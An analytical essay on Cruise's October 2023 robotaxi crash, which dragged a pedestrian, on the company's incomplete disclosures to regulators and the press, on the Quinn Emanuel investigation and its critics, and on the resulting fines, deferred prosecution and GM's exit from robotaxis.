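# Cruise's collapse as a case study in safety culture and disclosure for autonomous systems

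## The October 2023 crash and what Cruise told regulators, the city and the press

Cruise, founded in San Francisco in 2013, developed robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver on board. General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016 and still owned about 79 percent of it in October 2023. Cruise opened a driverless ride service in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for rides in June 2022. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars ran over a pedestrian in the city and dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators came to believe that Cruise had kept the dragging from them, and within about three weeks of the crash it lost its permission to run driverless cars in California. GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024.

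Three public bodies had authority over the service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety nationwide. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits companies to run driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits them to carry paying passengers. Cruise's relations with regulators were already delicate before the October crash. The safety engineer Philip Koopman recounts in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that a Cruise car collided with a fire truck in August 2023, a week after a contested CPUC approval, and that the DMV then asked the company to scale back. Cruise was due to meet the DMV's director about expanding its fleet again on the day after the October crash.

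The car in the crash had no passengers and no safety driver on board who could take over from the automated system. No one supervised it continuously from a distance either. Cruise relied on remote assistance from contractors in Arizona, who could see a car's video and data and send it guidance but did not drive it.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from one report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to establish what Cruise had told its regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the CPUC, together with a redacted analysis of the crash by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators.

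### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light and crossed Market Street. A pedestrian had stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking, and afterwards fled. The impact carried her onto the Nissan's bonnet and roof, then threw her into the Cruise car's path.

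The pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car was travelling at about 19 mph, began to brake a quarter of a second before contact, and struck her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the car might not have been able to avoid her. Exponent also calculated that a braking command could have succeeded if issued at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was when she landed. Koopman takes this to show that the car had time to stop, but that was true only if the software reacted instantly or had already treated the Nissan's collision two seconds earlier as a warning, which it had not.

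No other vehicle was involved in what happened next. After a collision, Cruise's software selected either an emergency stop or a move out of traffic, depending partly on where on the car the impact had occurred. To locate the impact, it used the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. The lidar, a set of laser sensors, had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a labelling error in its map kept the software from detecting this.

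The car started again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. During this pullover manoeuvre it dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, only because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop. Such manoeuvres aim to reach a stopped state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman points out that this is not necessarily the state with the lowest risk. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without finding out what.

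### What Cruise knew on the morning of 3 October

Some of Cruise's contractors saw signs of the dragging that night. According to a Cruise employee's notes from a week later, one remote assistance operator remembered seeing and hearing "the bumps", and another remembered that the car was already pulling over. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood along the car's path, and the pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee understood on 2 October what had happened. The firm also identified no "Cruise employee" who had opened the remote assistance data before an engineer did so early the next morning. Koopman considers that statement easy to misunderstand because the remote assistance staff were contractors.

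That engineer was Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity. At 3:45 a.m. he posted in the company's "war room" Slack channel, where 77 employees were present. He had deduced from the data that the car moved one or two car lengths after the impact. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it kept moving, and Wood replied, "I believe so."

More than 100 people attended a crisis management meeting at 6:00 a.m. and discussed the movement. At 6:25 the chief operating officer, Gil West, messaged six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. Three minutes later a link to the Full Video, a 45-second recording from nine cameras that showed the dragging, appeared in the war room. The video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system alerted staff only after all of the car's other data had uploaded. The senior leadership met at 6:45 and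 discussed the dragging again. The two meetings, both held before Cruise briefed any officials, drew 109 individuals plus five conference rooms of staff.

Knowledge of the dragging did not reliably reach the people who gave the briefings. Prashanthi Raman, the vice president for global government affairs, said she did not know of it when she briefed the Mayor's Office that morning, although records list her as attending the 6:00 a.m. meeting. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he attended the DMV briefing and still did not know about the dragging when it ended.

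### What each audience heard and saw

Cruise's staff planned to outline the crash to each set of officials, play the Full Video and wait for questions. Interviewees repeatedly described this approach as "the video speaks for itself". The table follows Quinn Emanuel except for the regulators' side, which comes from the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) and the *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023), the sworn statement of the CPUC analyst who took Cruise's call.

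| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise said | What Cruise showed | When the dragging became clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's Office, morning | An outline of the crash, without the dragging | The Full Video, over a poor connection | Not at the meeting; nobody discussed it |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | An outline, without the dragging | The Full Video in part; the connection failed | That afternoon, from a copy that Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m. |
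| DMV, 11:30 a.m. | An outline; some staff also recall the words "minimal risk condition" | Disputed: the Full Video with interruptions (most Cruise attendees), or footage ending at the first stop (California DMV) | Later, through another agency; the Full Video arrived on 13 October |
| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m., by telephone | That the car stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance (Kong) | Nothing; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | 19 October, when Cruise sent the Full Video |
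| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Confirmed the movement when officials asked | The Full Video, several times, without interruption | During the meeting |
| Press, through the afternoon | That the car "came to a complete stop" after the impact | A 21-second clip that left out the dragging | 6 October, when *Forbes* quoted a local politician |

The plan depended on a working internet connection and on officials who knew what to ask. At the NHTSA meeting, Wood played the video from his home computer, and connection problems made the picture repeatedly freeze or go blank. During one showing, he paused the video after the impact to take questions and never resumed it. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* gives the same account of the failure as the company's lawyers.

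It is harder to explain why nobody from Cruise then told NHTSA what the missing part contained. Notes from the team's preparatory meeting describe the car's movement as the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had drafted an answer in case the subject came up. NHTSA had already touched on the subject in its email accepting the offer of a briefing, which asked about the control of the vehicle "following impact" and whether the car or its remote assistants could tell that someone was trapped underneath. During the meeting an official repeated the question about the trapped pedestrian, and Wood answered that they could. Someone then said that the last thing one would want to do is move with a pedestrian under the car. Accounts differ on whether Wood or the official said it first, and the remark probably concerned the rescue. But the car had moved with the pedestrian under it, and none of the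 six Cruise employees present corrected the impression that it had not. One of them, the lawyer Andrew Rubenstein, wrote to a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out "before the vehicle started moving again".

It is still unclear which video the DMV saw. Most of the Cruise attendees remembered the Full Video, and Wood's media player listed no other file in its history. But one Cruise attendee, like the DMV, recalled that the company had not shown it, and the meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip. A forensic search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the Full Video, and that the officials had quite possibly been unable to see the dragging. The firm also called the question "beside the point", because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging in words. That seems right, since a passing reference to a "minimal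 risk condition" would not tell a listener that a woman was under the car. David Estrada, the head of government affairs, had also left the dragging out of a written summary he emailed to the DMV's director at 8:28 that morning. Quinn Emanuel found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed it.

On 10 October the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed the agency a longer compilation from six cameras, but it left out the low front views that captured the impact and the pullover most clearly. The officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the Full Video the same day. At a meeting on 16 October a Highway Patrol official told Cruise it had an "affirmative duty" to tell regulators things they had not asked about. The idea of volunteering material facts to a regulator, usually called affirmative disclosure, recurs throughout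 the later argument over Cruise.

The dispute with the CPUC centers on one telephone call. Jose Alvarado, of Cruise's government affairs staff, told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered to play the Full Video for Ashlyn Kong and warned her that it was hard to watch, and that she had declined. Kong declared under penalty of perjury that he neither showed nor offered any footage. Documents from before the dispute give Cruise's account some support. On 10 October Raman wrote in an internal comment that "we offered but did not screen share". But she had not made the call herself, so her comment is mainly evidence of what Cruise's staff believed at the time. Both sides accept that Alvarado did not mention the dragging. He was following approved talking points, which omitted it.

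The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requested information in writing on 5 October, and Cruise replied on the due date, 19 October. Its written answer described the car "pulling out of the lane" without saying that anyone was beneath it; only the attached Full Video showed that. On 24 October Cruise published a blog post claiming that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators shortly after the crash, "including the full video". The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called this misleading and counted 15 days in which Cruise had withheld a full account. Cruise's own messages support the commission's account, whatever Alvarado offered on the telephone. About an hour before the post went up, Raman asked Alvarado whether Cruise had proactively shared the video with the CPUC, and he answered, "No, we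 didn't share, but we did offer."

The video played clearly when Cruise showed it to the city's transport, police and fire officials. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and the group watched the recording as many as half a dozen times. "This car moves with the woman underneath it, is that what we are seeing?" one official asked, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never watched the Full Video. One of them described seeing the car start again as a "jolt of lightning". These reactions suggest that officials in other meetings would also have noticed the movement if they had seen the video clearly.

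Cruise gave the press a false statement. Its communications staff drafted the line about a "complete stop" shortly after midnight, before they knew of the dragging. At 6:45 a.m. senior leaders, who by then knew of it, decided to leave the public statement unchanged; one interviewee recalled the argument that editing it would damage credibility. Staff kept giving reporters the line and screen-sharing the short clip well into the afternoon. CNBC, ABC News and Engadget all reported that the car had stopped. On 5 October a *Forbes* reporter asked Cruise directly about the dragging, having heard of it from Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors. Cruise chose not to answer. The head of communications thought the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". The "complete stop" line stayed in Cruise's talking points until 13 October, when a company lawyer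 objected to it.

### The written reports to NHTSA

Cruise was also legally required to report the crash to NHTSA in writing. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, signed in 2024, sets out the version in force at the time of the crash, as amended in April 2023. A company had to file a report within one day of learning of a crash and update it on the tenth day. If it later received materially new information, it had to file another update by the fifteenth of the following month. The form called for a written account of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

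Cruise filed its 1-day report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, with a narrative that ended at the collision. A paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging, had drafted it and sent it to three people for approval. Two of them, Rubenstein and the deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, had attended the NHTSA briefing that morning. The "biggest issue" remark in the preparatory notes is a record of Fenrick's view. The reviewers' edits included changing "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the car's movement after the collision.

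The 10-day report, which Quinn Emanuel dates to 10 October and NHTSA to 11 October, repeated the same narrative and stated that there were no updates. The paralegal had asked colleagues for any news of the incident, particularly the pedestrian's condition. An employee who dealt with the police replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and filed the report without any lawyer reviewing it.

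Some Cruise staff later argued that the order required them only to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred, and that the agency already had the video. Cruise had sent NHTSA the Full Video about an hour before it filed the 1-day report. But the staff's reading of the order is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details", and Cruise eventually admitted in a criminal case that the report was false. Cruise corrected the record on 3 November, in what Quinn Emanuel calls the 30-day report. GM had pressed for the change and Bleich ordered it, although Rubenstein doubted it was necessary. The new text said that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward".

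### Suspension, pause and recall

NHTSA acted first, opening a preliminary investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. It cited this crash and three other incidents.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. The department issued a separate order for each permit. Both orders rest on the same facts, that the car moved with a person underneath it and that Cruise did not disclose this on 3 October, but the legal grounds differ. For the deployment permit, which covered the commercial service, the DMV found that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had "misrepresented" information about the safety of its technology. For the driverless testing permit, the California DMV (2023) found that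 public safety required immediate suspension, and that Cruise's omission had made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public. The Quinn Emanuel report quotes only the grounds for the testing permit, and so leaves out the DMV's formal accusation of misrepresentation.

In California, Cruise could still test with safety drivers but could no longer carry the public in driverless cars. The CPUC suspended its passenger permit soon after the DMV acted, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*.

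On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety staff raised the possibility of grounding the fleet until they could improve the cars' ability to detect a person close to or underneath them. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. On 27 October, three days after the suspension, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets. It later also stopped supervised and manual driving of its automated cars, and confirmed this in a public statement the following January.

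On 2 November the company filed a recall covering 950 of its automated driving systems. Cruise told NHTSA that after some collisions the software could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for instance when a pedestrian was lying on the ground in front of it. Cruise undertook to fix the defect with a software update before any driverless car returned to the road. The company said that with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October.

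## What investigators and safety engineers said went wrong inside Cruise

Cruise and GM hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October 2023, the day after the California suspensions. Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, had suggested an outside review because he expected the dispute with the DMV to be hard to win. Bleich wrote that the word of Cruise's employees "won't be trusted", and that the company should consider both commissioning a review and "how to message it", in an exchange reproduced in the programmer and blogger Dan Luu's notes on the firm's report. The investigation was therefore partly an attempt to regain credibility, but Cruise gave the lawyers unlimited access to its records, and much of what they published is damaging to the company.

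### What Quinn Emanuel concluded

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence reviewed "to date" did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Its main reason was that on 3 October Cruise had sent the Full Video to NHTSA and shown it to city officials, who were free to discuss it with other agencies. The firm found it implausible that Cruise would give the video to one regulator while trying to hide it from another.

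That is a good argument against a plan to suppress the recording, but a weaker one against the possibility that staff supplied the evidence, noticed that officials had missed the dragging, and kept quiet. In an exchange after the DMV briefing, which Luu also reproduces, two senior employees remarked that "no regulator has really clued in" to the car's second movement. Another employee wrote that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". Quinn Emanuel answered that such relief does not prove an intent to deceive "in the first instance". That is true, but it leaves open what people intended once they knew officials had missed the dragging. When Cruise announced the findings, it limited the conclusion about intent to its oral briefings on 3 October. It later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false written crash report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

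Quinn Emanuel blamed the failure on poor leadership, mistakes of judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the government and the public. "There was no captain of the ship", the lawyers wrote. Different employees attended each briefing, senior leaders missed several of them, and nobody brought the teams together afterwards to compare notes. Comparing notes would have shown that only the city's officials had asked about the dragging. At about midday on 3 October, engineers showed senior leaders a chart of the car's second movement. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise should have corrected the record after that, regardless of what the employees giving the earlier briefings had known.

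Vogt, the chief executive, and West, the chief operating officer, disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the crash. Some staff proposed that a smaller group keep meeting. Bleich supported the idea, but no one carried it out. Three weeks later Vogt complained that he had received "inconsistent reports as to what was shared" with regulators. The lawyers thought that his complaint, if true, was further evidence that Cruise needed new leaders.

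The fixation on the press began with the first news stories, which blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, as did a fire department statement. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong. The company counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, its biggest spike for any incident. Raman wrote that "we are under siege". Quinn Emanuel accepted that Cruise had good reason to correct the stories, but found that its leaders let this concern overtake everything else. Cruise was similarly defensive with NHTSA. When the agency told the company that it would open an investigation, staff prepared to reply that the decision "makes us question the motivations" behind it.

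Cruise's procedure for written crash reports also made omissions easy. The paralegal who prepared them needed approval to add new information to an update, but could decide alone that there was nothing to add. The employee who set up the reporting system was on holiday at the time of the crash, and later said the dragging should have been in the report. Koopman objects to the emphasis on a poorly supervised paralegal, because the deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved the first report's incomplete account.

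The firm recommended that Cruise:

- set up a small regulatory team of lawyers, engineers, and safety, communications and government affairs staff, reporting to the chief executive, with board oversight;
- replace the huge crisis meetings with a small team that stays in place until the crisis is over;
- have both a regulatory lawyer and a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve every crash report, and amend reports as new facts emerge;
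- question witnesses and remote assistance staff promptly, using investigators whom it employs directly;
- train staff to treat regulators as partners, and remove those who refuse to.

These measures would probably have improved the reporting of the crash. None of them would have changed how the car behaved.

### What the report left out

Quinn Emanuel left the safety of Cruise's cars and operations to engineers, but Exponent excluded Cruise's "overall safety systems, culture, and technology" from its work. So neither firm examined the company's safety culture directly, although Quinn Emanuel's account of Cruise's response contains much evidence about it.

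The law firm represented both Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators, so its account of the briefings rests mainly on Cruise's documents and employees' memories. Cruise had already cut 24 percent of its workforce in December when the firm's lawyers learned of the two remote assistance operators who had reported seeing or hearing signs of the dragging. One operator declined an interview and the other did not reply. The firm also failed to reach four other contractors who had been at the scene. The lawyers did not consider the missing interviews essential to the report's accuracy. That is hard to accept on the question of what people knew on the night of the crash, because these contractors were among the most likely to know.

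The law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn's report quotes Cruise's internal messages at length but includes nothing from GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about GM's dealings with Cruise. The lawyers mention that GM urged Cruise to disclose the dragging in its third report to NHTSA, but they give no names, quotations or sources for this. Smith also criticises the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which conceal even the number of cameras on the car.

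Smith thinks Quinn Emanuel was also too lenient about how Cruise treated the press. He believes Cruise misled the public, and at some point did so intentionally. The messages support this view. After senior leaders had discussed the dragging, one employee said they were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner", and staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped. Quinn Emanuel called this treatment of the media "untrue and inappropriate", but its formal conclusion about intent covered only regulators.

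News coverage blurred some of these distinctions. Luu read five stories about the report and suspected that four of the writers had not read it. He does not name them, but such mistakes are easy to find. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete file, and the connection problems affected the live showings, but Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) stated that Cruise had sent only part of the video. It also attributed the analysis to GM's "own investigation team". The lawyers found only that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's staff had intentionally deceived or misled regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported this as a finding that staff "didn't intentionally deceive or mislead regulators".

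Luu thinks that Cruise comes out of the full report looking both better and worse than it did in the press. He argues that conduct the lawyers condemned is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than at most of the large ones. A former self-driving industry executive, whom Luu does not name, suggested that companies learn to handle serious incidents by dealing with many small ones, and become bad at it if they can cover the small ones up. This may be true in general, but neither Luu nor the executive offers evidence that Cruise had covered up small incidents.

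### Whether the car could have avoided the collision

In *Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Incident Report* (2024), on his Safe Autonomy blog, Koopman complained that "remarkably little" of the published material concerned safety. His longer analysis begins with the collision, for which Cruise had persistently blamed the Nissan's driver. Exponent's summary helped Cruise's case by stating that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Koopman compared this statement with measurements elsewhere in the document. The table gives the main ones, with two early speeds that he read from Exponent's graphs.

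| Seconds before the Cruise car hit her | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | Pedestrian steps into the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 | She leaves that lane | 13.5 mph |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 | The software commands the car to brake | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |

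Exponent calculated 0.78 seconds as the last moment for braking by comparing the distance to the point of contact with the car's minimum stopping distance, allowing for the delay in its brakes. Koopman is therefore right that the laws of physics did not make the collision inevitable, but any delay in recognising the pedestrian would have led to contact. Koopman concedes in a shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), that some delay may be unavoidable in a real system. Exponent accepted that a quicker response could still have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

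The case that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian is stronger if one starts from the Nissan's collision with her, which happened in view of its cameras. That collision came 2.1 seconds before the last moment for braking, and on Exponent's own figures, braking at any point in that interval would have stopped the Cruise car in time. This is hard to reconcile with the summary's claim that reacting to the Nissan's collision might not have helped, although the redactions may hide an assumption that explains it. The software had been tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, but in planning the car's path it did not consider that one might hit the other. It then lost track of her, and the car sped up slightly.

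Exponent's conclusion that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported. Exponent assumed that a driver surprised at night takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond and then just over a second to brake to a stop, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The Nissan hit the pedestrian only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Koopman objects that Cruise could not fairly use human limits as a defense, because the industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people.

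He also argues that the car should not have accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. He reads California's traffic code as requiring drivers to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk, but the clause he quotes allows them to "take any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian instead. His argument concerns only the first impact. The Nissan's driver had no part in the Cruise car moving again.

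### How Cruise handled the emergency

Remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. What they saw and heard did not reach the people running the response. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team classified it as a minor collision, and took nearly two more hours to raise it to the most serious level. Wood had to work out the dragging from remote assistance data because nobody had told him. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise spoke to the remote operators about the crash until an internal review a week later. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman adds that neither Cruise nor its contractors appear to have done so.

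Cruise had a written playbook for serious incidents, which set out who should lead and what to do in each phase, from securing the scene to the weeks afterwards. At least one interviewee said staff had "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive", and Quinn Emanuel thought other facts supported this. Koopman notes that the report mentions no practice drills. He recommends regular exercises involving contractors and senior leaders, with a script for passing on bad news. His proposal goes further than Quinn Emanuel's advice to revise the protocol and follow it, and seems more likely to work, because people under pressure tend to abandon procedures they have never used.

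Koopman also criticises Vogt and West for keeping the fleet running, which they justified by its overall safety record and the rarity of such a crash. But rare events account for much of the danger on the roads, and analysts commonly count deaths per 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles, far too few to show that such events were acceptably rare. The later recall also confirmed that other cars had the same fault.

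Quinn Emanuel recorded the decision without judging it, because vehicle safety was outside its remit. Koopman argues that a pause would have let staff focus on finding the faults and shown regulators that Cruise put safety first. The second benefit is less certain, because pausing alone would not have disclosed the dragging to the DMV.

### Growth and investor pressure

There is plenty of evidence that Cruise was in a hurry, though Quinn Emanuel's summary of causes does not mention pressure from investors. GM's annual report for 2022 gave Cruise's goal as delivering self-driving services "as soon as possible", while also calling safety "the gating metric". Cruise had explored expanding to Phoenix, Austin, Nashville, Japan and Dubai. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024), which drew on people who had attended management meetings, reported a race to expand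 before Cruise's rival Waymo and a revenue goal of $1 billion.

Cruise did not change this course after a warning in August 2023. Hetzner (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis* that Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its San Francisco fleet after the fire truck collision, which had sent a passenger to hospital. According to Koopman, Cruise kept expanding within the new limit and planned to launch in Los Angeles and other cities. On 23 October, three weeks after the pedestrian crash, it was still asking a political consultant to find out why the DMV had stopped communicating about enlarging the San Francisco fleet. The consultant answered that the DMV was angry and might revoke Cruise's permission to operate.

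Missy Cummings, who runs George Mason University's robotics centre, also criticised Cruise's pace. George Mason University's *NPR* (2024), a notice about a radio story, includes her remark that Cruise "just kept charging ahead", and that she and her colleagues had expected it to have the industry's worst accident. Koopman cites her written commentary on the Quinn Emanuel report for more on the poor coordination between remote staff and managers. In the radio remark she agrees with him that the trouble began before the crash, whereas Quinn Emanuel concentrated on how Cruise dealt with regulators afterwards. But she was speaking after the event and may have remembered her prediction as firmer than it was, and she does not explain in the remark why Cruise was hurrying.

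It is harder to show that the hurry caused the failures. Quinn Emanuel comes closest when it describes executives turning to the press as bad coverage mounted "at a time when Cruise was seeking to expand in San Francisco". That makes it plausible that they kept quiet about the dragging partly to protect the expansion. The connection to other decisions is an inference. Koopman believes that Cruise removed safety drivers too early and that a safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging. Earlier incidents in which driverless cars obstructed emergency crews support his view of the timing. He is more tentative about the motive, writing that the removal "seems motivated by business and publicity interests", and he cites no internal document. California's regulators had also approved driverless operation. The only reasons on record for not grounding the fleet are the safety reasons that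 Vogt and West gave.

Pressure from outside the company may also have contributed to the dragging. Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed its cars to pull over immediately after some collisions because the public and city officials had complained about stalled robotaxis blocking the streets. He offers this only as a possibility, because the published part of Exponent's analysis gives no reason for pulling over except to reach a minimal risk condition.

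The claim about investors is even narrower and mostly concerns GM, Cruise's majority owner. Quinn Emanuel quotes no message in which GM or any other shareholder pressed Cruise to expand faster or to keep quiet about the dragging. In the one intervention it describes, GM pushed for fuller disclosure. That is only weak evidence in GM's favour, because GM was one of the firm's clients and, as Smith observed, the report omits GM's internal discussions. Any proof that investors drove the expansion would probably be in GM's exchanges with Cruise over growth targets, none of which Quinn Emanuel published.

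## The penalties, the criminal admission and General Motors' exit

In 2024 Cruise settled with three public authorities, for a total of $2,112,500, over what it had told them about the crash. Several people who had led its response had left by then. Cruise (2024) told the CPUC in January that nine employees, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams, had left after an initial analysis of the incident. Vogt and the chief product officer had also left.

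### The CPUC's $112,500

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) opened the first case on 1 December 2023. The commission's Rule 1.1 forbids anyone doing business with the commission from misleading it. A company can break the rule by leaving out an essential fact, even if it did not mean to mislead, so the commission did not need to determine what Cruise's staff intended.

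The size of the penalty was less certain. One section of the state's utilities code allowed fines of up to $100,000 per offence and another up to $7,500, and the commission could treat each day as a separate offence. Fifteen days at the higher rate would have come to $1.5 million, about the figure the Associated Press (2023) reported as possible.

Cruise asked for mediation and offered $75,000, or $5,000 a day for 15 days. The judge, Robert Mason, refused. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), he wrote that Cruise was the only party to the case and would be negotiating "against and with itself". He also told the company to explain why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 a day. Cruise raised its offer to that sum at a hearing on 6 February. Mason accepted the modified settlement on 20 June, according to the commission's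 *Monthly Activity Report* (2024).

Kachwala reported for Reuters that the commission called this the maximum penalty allowable. It was the maximum under the section Mason had chosen, but the commission had also listed the $100,000 section as an option. Cruise could have contested the use of that section because it covers violations for which the law provides no other penalty, and the law sets separate penalties for passenger carriers like Cruise. Because the case settled, nobody had to argue the point.

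Cruise also agreed to send the CPUC its federal crash reports when it sent them to NHTSA, and to file separate reports on collisions involving cars in its commercial service. Each month it would list every car that staff had to retrieve after it stopped in a traffic lane or near a rail crossing.

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) thought these terms too weak. It asked the commission to gather more evidence and change the settlement, or else hold the full hearing originally planned. It objected that the record rested on reports Cruise had commissioned, and that the settlement contained no acknowledgement of what had happened. It also rejected Quinn Emanuel's use of Cruise's meeting with city officials as evidence of good faith. This last objection is fair, because Cruise's staff confirmed the dragging at that meeting only after an official asked about it.

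The city's most practical complaint was that the settlement set no standard for handing over complete video and audio. Copies of the federal crash reports would not have helped the CPUC in October 2023, because the first two omitted the dragging. The settlement also did not ensure that the commission would get a full recording sooner next time.

Mason approved the deal anyway, writing that it would free the commission's staff to oversee Cruise rather than engage in "potentially protracted litigation" (quoted in SFist, 2024). That reasoning is hard to reconcile with his earlier assessment, cited in the city's filing, that a hearing would be neither costly nor slow.

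### NHTSA's $1.5 million

NHTSA signed its consent order with Cruise on 26 September 2024. Federal vehicle safety law lets the agency demand crash reports and seek a civil penalty from a company that fails to provide them properly, with each day counting as a separate violation. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew of the dragging when it filed its 1-day and 10-day reports. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million but did not admit in the order that this assertion was true.

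As part of the settlement, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them, adding details about what the automated system had done. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The amendments show that incomplete reporting was not confined to the October crash, though they do not show that Cruise had covered anything up.

The conditions were considerably tougher than California's. Cruise had to give NHTSA a plan for improving its crash reporting, and then report every 90 days on:

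- how many cars it ran and how far they drove, by postal area;
- software updates that affected their driving;
- known traffic violations;
- the measures it used to judge safety, including the results that would lead it to expand or cut back its operations.

The last item was more than paperwork, because NHTSA could have checked Vogt and West's decision not to ground the fleet against thresholds set in advance.

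GM's representatives were to attend quarterly meetings with NHTSA. The order released Cruise from civil penalties over all the crash reports it had filed up to then, but left open the agency's investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

### The criminal case and the question of intent

In November 2024 federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. Cruise admitted the charge and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the case while the company meets set conditions. Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine, cooperate with government investigations, run a safety compliance programme and report on it to prosecutors every year. Prosecutors can take the charge to court if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years. Lee (2024) reported in *Cruise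 pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* that the company had paid the fine by 26 November.

Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The criminal case conflicts with this finding less than it appears to, because the false record was the written 1-day report, and the U.S. Attorney's Office did not charge Cruise over that morning's briefing. The case is therefore compatible with the version of Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that Cruise announced, which covered only the oral briefings of 3 October.

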